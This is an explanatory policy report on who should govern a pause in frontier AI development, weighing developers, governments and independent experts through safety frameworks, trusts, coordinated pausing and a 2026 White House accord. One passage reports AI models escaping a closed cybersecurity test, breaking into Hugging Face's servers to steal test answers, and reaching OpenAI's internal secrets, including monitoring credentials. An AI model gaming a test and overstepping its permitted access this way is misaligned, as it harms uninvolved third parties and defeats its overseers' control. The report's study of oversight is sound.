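# Who should govern a pause in frontier AI development: companies, governments or independent experts

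## What pausing frontier AI means and which decisions it requires

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A small number of companies, called developers in this report, do that work. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. A pause in frontier AI development is a temporary halt to training or releasing models above some level of capability or computing power. Campaigners have asked for one since 2023. In 2026 the heads of several developers publicly supported slowing down, while US officials were already holding back individual models. The question of who would have the authority to stop what, and for how long, became important.

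Training and release are separate stages, and a pause can apply to either. In training, a developer runs vast amounts of text and other data through a model on thousands of specialised chips, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the model does its tasks well. Release comes later, when outsiders get access to the model, usually through a service that the developer operates and can shut off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run or modify them, and a later order to pause would not retrieve the copies already downloaded.

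Release can also be partial. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the legal means of halting AI systems. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few organisations that defend against cyberattacks or run infrastructure. An order against Mythos could have left Fable available. An order that covered only release would not cover models a company keeps for itself. That gap mattered in July 2026, when an OpenAI prototype that the company never meant to release took part in a break-in at another firm.

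A pause on training can mean anything from cancelling a few very large runs to restricting what scientists may research. Nobody knows exactly what a model can do before it exists, but a developer knows roughly how much computing a planned run will take, so a limit can be based on that. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above agreed thresholds. Such a limit would not stop researchers from finding ways to get a better model out of the same chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, works from a draft agreement that would control chips and also restrict the research most likely to advance capabilities.

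### Pausing, pacing and banning

Company leaders now prefer to talk about pacing, which they distinguish from pausing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Developers would keep training models but take long enough over each one to make it safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Capabilities would still improve, but more slowly.

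A ban has no set end date. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. About 134,000 people have signed it. The signers would lift the ban once scientists broadly agreed that the work could proceed safely and the public firmly supported it. Unlike a six-month pause, which would expire on its own, the ban would remain until someone established that both conditions were met, which might never happen.

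People do conflate pausing AI with banning it. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes Senator Bernie Sanders as pushing both to force a pause and to make the most advanced AI illegal. Shutting down an AI system that is already running and misbehaving is a separate problem. According to *The Law of Stop*, the 2026 proposals do not address it, since they concern the speed of development.

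### Five decisions

A pause could be, for example, a six-month halt on any training run that uses more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total, a threshold chosen only for illustration. For that halt to work, someone has to make five decisions.

1. Somebody sets the trigger, the finding or event that is supposed to start the halt. It could be a failed safety test, an accident, or evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.
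2. Somebody orders the halt. Few triggers are beyond argument, so a person or body with authority has to declare that this test result or that accident counts, and tell the developers to stop.
3. Somebody checks compliance. A developer reports that its latest run took 9 × 10²⁶ operations, just under the line. Is that true? And did the company train the same model further a week later, in a second run that it counted separately?
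4. Somebody punishes breaches, whether with a fine, a bar on selling the model, the loss of access to chips, or just bad publicity.
5. Somebody lifts the halt. After six months it may lapse by itself. Or a body may have to certify that the danger has passed, or may have the power to add another six months.

Others divide the work differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, lists what triggers a pause, what lifts it and "who adjudicates", and adds that each participant must be able to verify that the others have stopped. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* sorts the tasks into governance, enforcement and verification. The five-way split has the advantage of separating jobs that require different abilities. Reading a safety test takes technical knowledge, but that knowledge doesn't give anyone the legal power to fine a company.

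One body doesn't have to do all five jobs. The usual candidates are companies, governments and independent experts. With three candidates for each of five jobs, there are 3⁵ = 243 ways to assign them, not counting arrangements where two bodies share a job or nobody does it. Most of these make little sense, but several are plausible. For example, scientists might set the trigger, a government agency order the halt, evaluators working inside the companies check it, and courts deal with breaches. The agency could then lift the halt only if the scientists agreed. Alternatively, developers might write their own triggers and decide for themselves when to stop, with outsiders only confirming that they did.

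The split matters because a body can use one of these powers to weaken another. A company that defines the trigger for a pause can set it so high that no government ever gets to order one. An agency that has full authority to order a halt but cannot inspect data centres depends on whoever does the checking. If a pause has no fixed end, whoever can lift it in effect decides how long it lasts.

### The 2023 open letter

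The Future of Life Institute published its open letter on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The signers, who eventually numbered more than 31,000, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They said they were not asking for a halt to AI development in general. Using GPT-4 as the capability limit made the proposal easy to understand, but the limit would have been harder to apply, since the letter contains no method for deciding whether a half-trained model is "more powerful" than another.

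The letter's best-known line is "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." The decisions included whether to let machines flood people's information channels with propaganda, whether to automate away all jobs, and whether to risk losing control of civilization. The signers objected to letting executives settle where the technology goes, but that objection is not a plan for governing the pause. In fact, the letter first called on the labs to pause voluntarily, in a public and verifiable way, with every key actor included. Governments should "step in and institute a moratorium" only if that could not happen quickly.

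The Future of Life Institute proposed a large role for independent experts in the pause. Labs and experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols together, which outside experts would then audit and oversee. The protocols had to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a very demanding standard from criminal law. The signers of its open letter also wanted new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm that AI causes.

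The letter addresses some of the five decisions more fully than others. The signers believed the conditions for a pause had already been met. They quoted an OpenAI statement that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and answered that the point was now. Developers would order the halt, and governments would step in if they did not. But the letter names nobody to check compliance during the six months and sets no penalty for a lab that continues training. It also leaves open who would judge whether the protocols were good enough for training to resume.

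No such pause followed. Amodei now argues that the idea made little sense at the time because nobody had a good answer to what they would do with the extra months. Models in 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so Amodei compares studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour to doing human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 give researchers far more to study. But this argument concerns only when to pause, and the letter's arrangements would have had the same gaps in any year.

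### From June to September 2026

The 2026 calls for a pause came from inside the companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) begins its account on 7 April, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The disclosure so alarmed the Trump administration that it became the gatekeeper for new models.

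On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. It disclosed that its model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code being added to its codebase as of May, and warned that AI might be close to building its successors. Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and that it expected to use that option itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a pause would require several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. A single lab could stop immediately, but Anthropic thought this would mostly change who was in front. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed an international organisation whose aims would include "slowing frontier development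 when needed", Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

The US government was already blocking models at the release stage. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that its capabilities resembled those that had led to the Anthropic restrictions. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes a government restricting and selectively releasing models "with few rules or transparency".

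People on every side now cite an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. As Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026), OpenAI said its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype had been taking a cybersecurity test in a closed environment. They got out, used a previously unknown flaw to reach the open internet, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to steal the test answers, though nobody had told them to attack anyone. Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own testing.

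More serious details emerged in August. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Axios covered in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents had run their code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and taken full control of at least one. They had also broken into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

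The prototype was internal-only, so a rule that applies only at release would not have covered it. OpenAI had, however, pledged in its safety framework (a developer's published policy on which dangers would make it add safeguards or stop) to pause development if a model reached the "critical" tier of risk, until it could build better controls. Nolan reported in late July that several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed that line, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. Altman said the company paused some of its training, but OpenAI itself had set the threshold, held the evidence, and decided whether the threshold had been met.

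A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the frontier developers published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported 1,224 a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and by early August the programmer Simon Willison was quoting 1,324. The signers' only request was that Washington support international work on the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said that each company and country is under heavy competitive pressure not to slow down by itself, and that the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist.

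They did not ask any company to stop or slow down in July 2026, or say who should control the tools once someone had built them. According to the statement, "industry, government, and society at large" might all need the option to buy time, which leaves open nearly all of the 243 arrangements.

Amodei signed the statement, along with several Anthropic co-founders, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. An early tally that TheZvi reproduces found 546 signers at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and DeepMind. Based on LinkedIn headcounts, that is about 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of staff, though these figures are rough. The signers were disproportionately senior. xAI was notably absent. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language. Semafor,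 a news site, reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, unlike Zhao, did not support the statement's position. He argued in *The Wall Street Journal* against restricting superintelligence to a few institutions, and was surprised to find the discussion "so filled with doom".

The signers shared a request but wanted different things. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether or when slowing down would be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for how to do it. Another OpenAI signer was "not in favor of stopping" at all. But OpenAI's Leo Gao wrote that survival requires a coordinated slowdown, and his colleague Micah Carroll could imagine urgently wanting an indefinite ban in the near future. Jason Wolfe, also at OpenAI, said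 that democratic processes, not individual labs, should set the pace. The signers agree on wanting the ability to slow down, and most seem to go no further than that. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the wording far too soft for people who believe that AI might kill everyone, though soft wording was probably also necessary to get so many of them to sign.

On September 6, Pachocki published an essay saying that no lab had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue what its makers intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Two days later, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned over what Coxon called a race to self-improving superintelligence. The government rejected a pause that same day. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" because China wouldn't, Axios reported in *Labs are begging for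 someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

On Saturday 12 September, the heads of four rival companies came out in broad agreement within nine hours. Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls, wrote within about an hour that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for government. He wrote that if they didn't, everyone would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an industry's attempt to shape its regulation to suit itself.

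The other three had endorsed pacing, which has three steps, each with different people in charge. First, every developer would host embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately and asked governments to require it of the others. The arrangement is modeled on banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

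None of that was binding by the end of the month. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of the largest companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Amodei, one of the signers, told reporters that "the mechanism, how we address those risks is still under discussion".

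## The case for leaving the decision with the developers

At the end of September 2026, each developer still decided for itself when to stop a training run. One argument for keeping it that way is that developers are the first to find out that a model is dangerous. Amodei wrote in a post, reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026. The public learned on 7 April how good Mythos was at finding security flaws. Until then, few people outside the company knew enough to call for a halt.

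Developers also know more about what to do next. In Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, estimated that only a few dozen people, and maybe a handful of organisations, could test models for dangerous capabilities. That number has presumably grown, but testing is the smaller part of the job. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), the first detailed plan for stopping several developers at once, Schuett and his colleague Jide Alaga expected the developer to do most of the work after a bad result, such as locking the model down. An outside auditor may be able to work out why a model failed a test, but somebody inside the company has to fix it.

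A developer can also act the same day, which a legislature can't. Training software regularly saves a copy of the model's parameters, so engineers can halt a run in the afternoon and resume from the latest copy a month later, losing little except time on expensive chips. They lose less of that time if the company has other work ready for the chips, which Alaga and Schuett advise developers to plan in advance. A company can also relax its own rule within days if the danger turns out to be smaller than it feared, whereas a law written around last year's models may stay in force long after anyone needs it.

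Another argument is commercial. Schuett told Marketplace that a model with dangerous capabilities is arguably "just not a good product". That is true of a model that deceives its users, but less true of Mythos, whose skill at finding security flaws was both the danger and the reason its first users wanted it.

So developers are well placed to stop, but they also stand to lose the most money by stopping. Amodei proposes to address this by making caution profitable.

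### The race to the top

In his September essay, Amodei accepted that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom on safety. He calls the opposite a race to the top, in which companies compete partly on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, explains how he expects a race to the top to work.

A company that builds frontier models carefully and still does good business shows its rivals that they could do the same. It publishes its safety techniques so that others can adopt them, and its risk analyses to help the public and governments supervise the industry. Its good practices attract staff and customers, and rivals copy the practices to compete. If all this works, the whole industry is safer than it would have been without that company.

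The most concrete part of the argument is about hiring. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks everyone who accepts a job to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always "become much more interested in X". Suppose X is publishing safety test results. A researcher with two offers picks the company that publishes and tells the other one why. After losing several researchers this way, the second company starts publishing too. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Amodei compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because it happens implicitly, through many separate choices.

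This is plausible, since good AI researchers are scarce and many of them care about safety. But the evidence is one chief executive's experience of recruiting, and the mechanism favours practices that job candidates can see, such as sharing test results. It is much harder for a company to show candidates that it is willing to abandon a training run next year if a test goes badly.

Amodei points out "a real tension" in the race to the top. Any company can pull the others up, and the leader can do so with the most force, but a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field. A pause weakens the leader's influence because it uses up the lead. Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models from general release until June 2026, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in hacking. By Amodei's estimate, in the post that Constantin covered, the delay probably used up "a significant chunk of a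 several-month model lead". After perhaps two or three delays like that, a company would no longer be in front, and its example would count for less. The race to the top is therefore a better argument for safeguards that a company can adopt while it goes on competing than for a long halt.

Amodei wrote the post in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic's response to the backlash over a leaked AI safety bill. He listed nine costly decisions, including the Mythos delay and biological safeguards so strict that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. If that's right, the market discouraged caution in this case. People disagree about whether developers in general have kept their safety promises.

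Amodei doesn't want to leave everything to the companies either. He has asked governments to require embedded evaluators, and his November essay is mostly a proposal for legislation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's October filing for its public share offering that Anthropic will host evaluators but won't otherwise pace itself unless the rest of the industry does too. But Amodei also writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop", so he still expects the company to make that judgment itself.

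### Safety frameworks, boards and trusts

A developer that governs its own pauses needs a rule for when to stop, and someone inside the company with the power to apply it even when the company would rather not. The rule is its safety framework, in which the company lists the dangers it is worried about, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and decides which test results would show that a model has become that capable. The company then commits to having certain safeguards in place before it trains or releases such a model. If a model reaches that level before the safeguards are ready, the company has to wait.

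Anthropic introduced its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes the company as saying that the policy implicitly required it to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its safety procedures. In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy, which it calls a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026). The company now writes Risk Reports, which explain why it is going ahead with a model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these reports assess both the overall risk and the marginal risk, which is the risk that Anthropic's own model adds to what already exists.

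Whether companies judge the total risk or only their marginal risk, meaning the risk their own model adds, can decide whether anyone stops. In an invented example, four companies already sell models that together create a 10% chance of a major attack this year, and a fifth company's model would raise it to 10.5%. The fifth company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is half a percentage point and carry on. Each of the other four can make much the same calculation about its own model, so nobody stops and the 10% risk remains. But the fifth company would hardly make anyone safer by stopping alone. GovAI notes that a Risk Report at least lets Anthropic signal that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high, even if it proceeds. Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve any decision to proceed that rests partly on marginal risk.

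That trust is the best-known attempt to give outsiders real power inside a developer. Its five trustees have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements to prevent them from having any financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) sets out the original plan, under which the trust would choose one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the trust's directors will make up a majority of the board after the share sale. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the trust the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to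 approve the reviewers.

On paper, people with no money at stake choose most of the board, but they don't control training runs. The trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy (*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Popular AI, 2026). Except in the marginal-risk cases that need their approval, trustees who thought a run was too dangerous would have to persuade the directors or replace them. The directors would then have to instruct or replace the chief executive before engineers stopped the run. This could take weeks. The executives have the power to stop a run the same day, and that speed is a large part of the case for developers.

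The trust's majority is also less secure than it looks. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that in early October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of the four was vacant. That left three directors from the trust and three others, and the chief executive, Amodei, had the right to break a tie. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust itself without the trustees' consent. After the share sale, a company belonging to Anthropic's seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

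OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI, has a more direct power than Anthropic's trustees, who act mainly by choosing directors and must approve a decision to proceed only in special cases. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. But halting a release is the strongest measure in the agreement, and OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that broke into Hugging Face. The committee is also part-time and depends on staff to tell it when something has gone wrong.

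### Coordinated Pausing

Arrangements like these stop one company at a time. If a developer halts a run because its model turns out to be good at designing pathogens, a rival with a similar model may be a few weeks from the same result and has no obligation to stop. Alaga and Schuett designed Coordinated Pausing to solve this problem. Under their scheme, when one developer's model fails a test, all the developers stop work on similar models.

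The pausing process begins with evaluations, which are tests for dangerous capabilities. Schuett gave Marketplace the example of a model that might copy itself and acquire resources. Testers break that ability into small tasks, such as creating a bitcoin wallet or solving a Captcha, and see how well the model does on each. He admitted that this is somewhat subjective. A model fails if it does too well. Its developer then stops training it, stops developing or releasing similar models, and restricts access to those already in use. Participants would therefore have to give up publishing open-weight frontier models, because nobody can recall them once they are published. The developer also stops publishing related research, because others could use it to build the same thing.

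Next, the other developers hear of the result directly, through a public announcement, or from a go-between such as an auditor, and pause in the same way. Meanwhile, the first developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, and investigates why it failed. It then tries to make the model safer and decides what limits to put on its use. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting this threshold higher than the one that started the pause, so that a model must pass harder and more varied tests before training continues.

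A pause of this kind starts only when there is evidence of danger, has no fixed length, and could happen many times, unlike the six-month halt in the 2023 open letter. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The terms are hard to define, though, and the two researchers leave the most important ones open. They don't say which results count as a failure. If the standard is too strict, the industry will stop constantly, and if it is too lax, a dangerous model will get through. They also don't say how similar a rival's model has to be before the rival must stop too, so any company facing an expensive pause would argue that its own model was different.

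The steps stay the same in all four versions of the scheme, but different people hold the power.

| | Voluntary pausing | Pausing agreement | Mutual auditor | Required pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Developers, a third party, or both | An auditor | One auditor for everyone | An auditor |
| Who checks that developers stop | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and public pressure | The other developers | The auditor | A regulator |
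| What a breach costs | Reputation | A contractual penalty | Damages for breach of contract | A fine |
| Who decides when to resume | Each developer | The developers together | The auditor | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest version to set up and was already close to what developers did in 2023. A developer publishes its test results before releasing a model, and if the results are alarming, outsiders press it to stop. Alaga and Schuett "would strictly prefer any of the other versions" to voluntary pausing. A company that writes its own tests can, even unintentionally, write ones that its models will pass, and public pressure fades when the press turns to other stories. Developers could instead sign a pausing agreement, a contract with penalties and an independent arbitrator. But a company that expects to earn more than the penalty can keep training and pay it, and competition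 law may forbid such a contract.

A mutual auditor is one organisation that tests every developer's models against the same thresholds, tells all the developers when a model fails, and decides when they can resume. Alaga and Schuett, who have worked out developer-led pausing in the most detail, think this comes close to the "sweet spot" between what would be good for society and what has a realistic chance of happening. So they would take the main decisions away from developers as soon as that became practical. Eventually they want the law to require pauses, partly because only then would a democratically legitimate body take part in the decision.

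A shared pause would also give each developer a reason to help its rivals with safety, since any failure would stop everybody. But a company that has fallen behind might welcome a pause as a chance to catch up, and the leader might trigger one dishonestly to hold the others back. Researchers could also keep improving their methods with small models during the pause, causing capabilities to jump when it ends. Alaga and Schuett raise all of these problems themselves and admit that there was no empirical evidence for the benefits, since the scheme was new.

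A critic of the plan doubted that there would ever be just one auditor, because auditing is profitable and the big accountancy firms are used to building teams for new technical markets. A developer would want an auditor reputable enough to reassure the public but loose enough to defer to the developer's own opinion of its models. Auditors would then compete for clients by being lenient, which would restart among them the race to the bottom that the plan was meant to prevent. An auditor that did order a pause might be sued by its client for lost profits.

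Alaga and Schuett considered using several auditors and requiring every developer to stop if any auditor failed a model. That would limit the damage from a single lenient auditor, because its client would still have to stop when a stricter one failed a rival's similar model. It would not help if every developer sought out a lenient auditor. A law could prevent this by making them all use the same auditor, but then the government would be deciding who runs the tests and the developers would no longer be governing themselves.

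### The White House accord

The companies' 2026 agreement with President Trump requires less of them than a pausing agreement would. Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with six executives, listed in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026): Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use it the same day.

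The accord has four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. In the first, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, both during training and after release. It watches for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently disclosed cases of their models doing this. In the second layer, an internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the problems it finds are fixed. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same controls. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company acts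 on them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

The auditor assesses only whether the company's controls are working as the company intends. If a developer knowingly went ahead with a dangerous model, and its monitoring correctly reported the danger to the board, an auditor could find that every control had worked.

Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. A signatory that ignored it would face no penalties, though it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

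Basu (2026) reports two very different readings of the accord in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and treated the matter as more or less settled. This fits his dare to OpenAI and Anthropic earlier in the month. Amodei, who had signed the accord, stressed that it was only "a start". The text supports both readings, since the signatories say that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but that they are committing to them regardless. Sacks has a point, because a board committee that has received written warnings will find it harder to claim later that nobody told it. But a warning doesn't oblige the committee to stop anything, so Amodei's reading is more accurate on the question of a pause.

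The accord changes little about the five decisions. It sets no common trigger for a pause, so each company relies on its own safety framework. The company's executives or board order any halt. The accord brings in new people only for checking. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check the controls, but they have no pause to verify. Nobody punishes a breach. The company decides when to resume training and doesn't need permission from its auditor or rivals.

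## The case for giving the decision to government

A company that signed the White House accord and then went on training a dangerous model would not be breaking any law. People who want government to decide object to leaving the decision to companies for three reasons. The public bears much of the risk but has no say. Company executives would lose money by stopping. Even executives who sincerely want to stop may continue because their rivals do. A person can accept one of these objections without the others, and they support somewhat different laws.

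### Legitimacy

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a cybersecurity test that Hugging Face had no part in and no say over. A worse accident could hurt people with even less connection to the company that caused it. The legitimacy argument is that people who bear a risk should have a say in whether anyone takes it. There are too many of them to ask one by one, so they need representatives, and elected officials are the representatives they can vote out. Customers can leave a company and shareholders can vote at its annual meeting, but most of the people an AI-designed virus might kill are neither customers nor shareholders.

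The signers of the 2023 open letter made this point when they complained about unelected tech leaders. A coalition made a more specific demand in a letter to Senate leaders, published on 16 September 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. Its members ranged from Common Cause and Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative think tank. Elsewhere, ARI accepts that standards should draw on many people's advice, but insists that government must have the final authority to set and enforce them.

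Amodei agrees with part of the case for letting government decide. In his September essay, he wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and he counted extra time for public debate among the benefits of pacing. He disagrees with supporters of government control about how much say society should have and at what point.

The legitimacy argument is strongest on the question of how much danger to accept. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is a factual question that an election can't settle. But whether faster medical research justifies a 1% chance of disaster is a value judgement, and engineers have no more right to make it than bus drivers do. Lawmakers don't always separate these questions. The original July version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the bills now in Congress, defined acceptable safety measures as those that make a model's expected benefits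 outweigh its catastrophic risk, and left the assessment to private organisations that the government would license. The legitimacy argument implies that elected officials should do that weighing themselves.

Two objections to giving government the decision are fair, but both apply more strongly to a chief executive. In the US bills, the official who would give the order is usually the Secretary of Commerce, who is not elected. And a model released in California can hurt someone in Kenya who has no vote in American elections. An elected government could also abuse the power to stop models or let the industry capture it, which is at least a reason to limit that power.

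Public opinion is less clear than either side tends to suggest. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, mention a poll for their newsletter, *Transformer*, which found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. The poll suggests that a politician who slowed AI might be popular, but it doesn't show that people want politicians to make all five decisions, since a voter could want a slowdown and still prefer that scientists decide when it starts. The legitimacy argument doesn't depend on such polls, because people can be entitled to a vote on something even when they think poorly of Congress.

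### Conflict of interest

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), published five days after Amodei's September essay, argues that a developer's concern about safety will give way to its commercial ambitions, even if that concern is real. Karpf grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. But Anthropic was winning the commercial race. It had just completed two profitable quarters in a row, was talking of a $30 trillion market, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". On this view, a more virtuous chief executive wouldn't solve the problem, because having that much money at stake predictably compromises good intentions.

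Karpf also thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. If government made every developer adopt the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, rivals would have to pay to catch up while Anthropic carried on as before. Anthropic could also revise its voluntary commitments whenever they interfered with its plans.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress is one test of this suspicion. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the confidential text, which Politico obtained in October. The draft would let government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's control. Anthropic was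 therefore proposing the conditions under which government could stop it, which is the kind of thing Karpf objects to. But it hadn't invented an especially lenient standard for itself, since the figures come from California's AI laws and the FRONTIER Act used nearly the same ones in July.

There is also some evidence that caution costs a developer less than Karpf assumes. At the end of November, Anthropic said it would delay pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. If investors like caution, the conflict of interest is smaller than it looks. But this was one morning's trading, and six weeks is a short delay. Shareholders may also have liked the rest of the announcement, in which Amodei proposed a law that would slow down Anthropic's competitors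 too. The conflict probably grows with the length of a halt, since a company could lose its lead in six months.

Karpf's best point is about Amodei's comparison of Anthropic's evaluators to bank supervisors. Banks accept supervisors only because the government requires them to, under threat of enormous fines, while Anthropic invited its evaluators. Karpf thinks the better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. Senator Adam Schiff (2026) draws a similar lesson from social media in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, writing that the past decade has shown what happens when Congress does nothing and technology companies regulate themselves.

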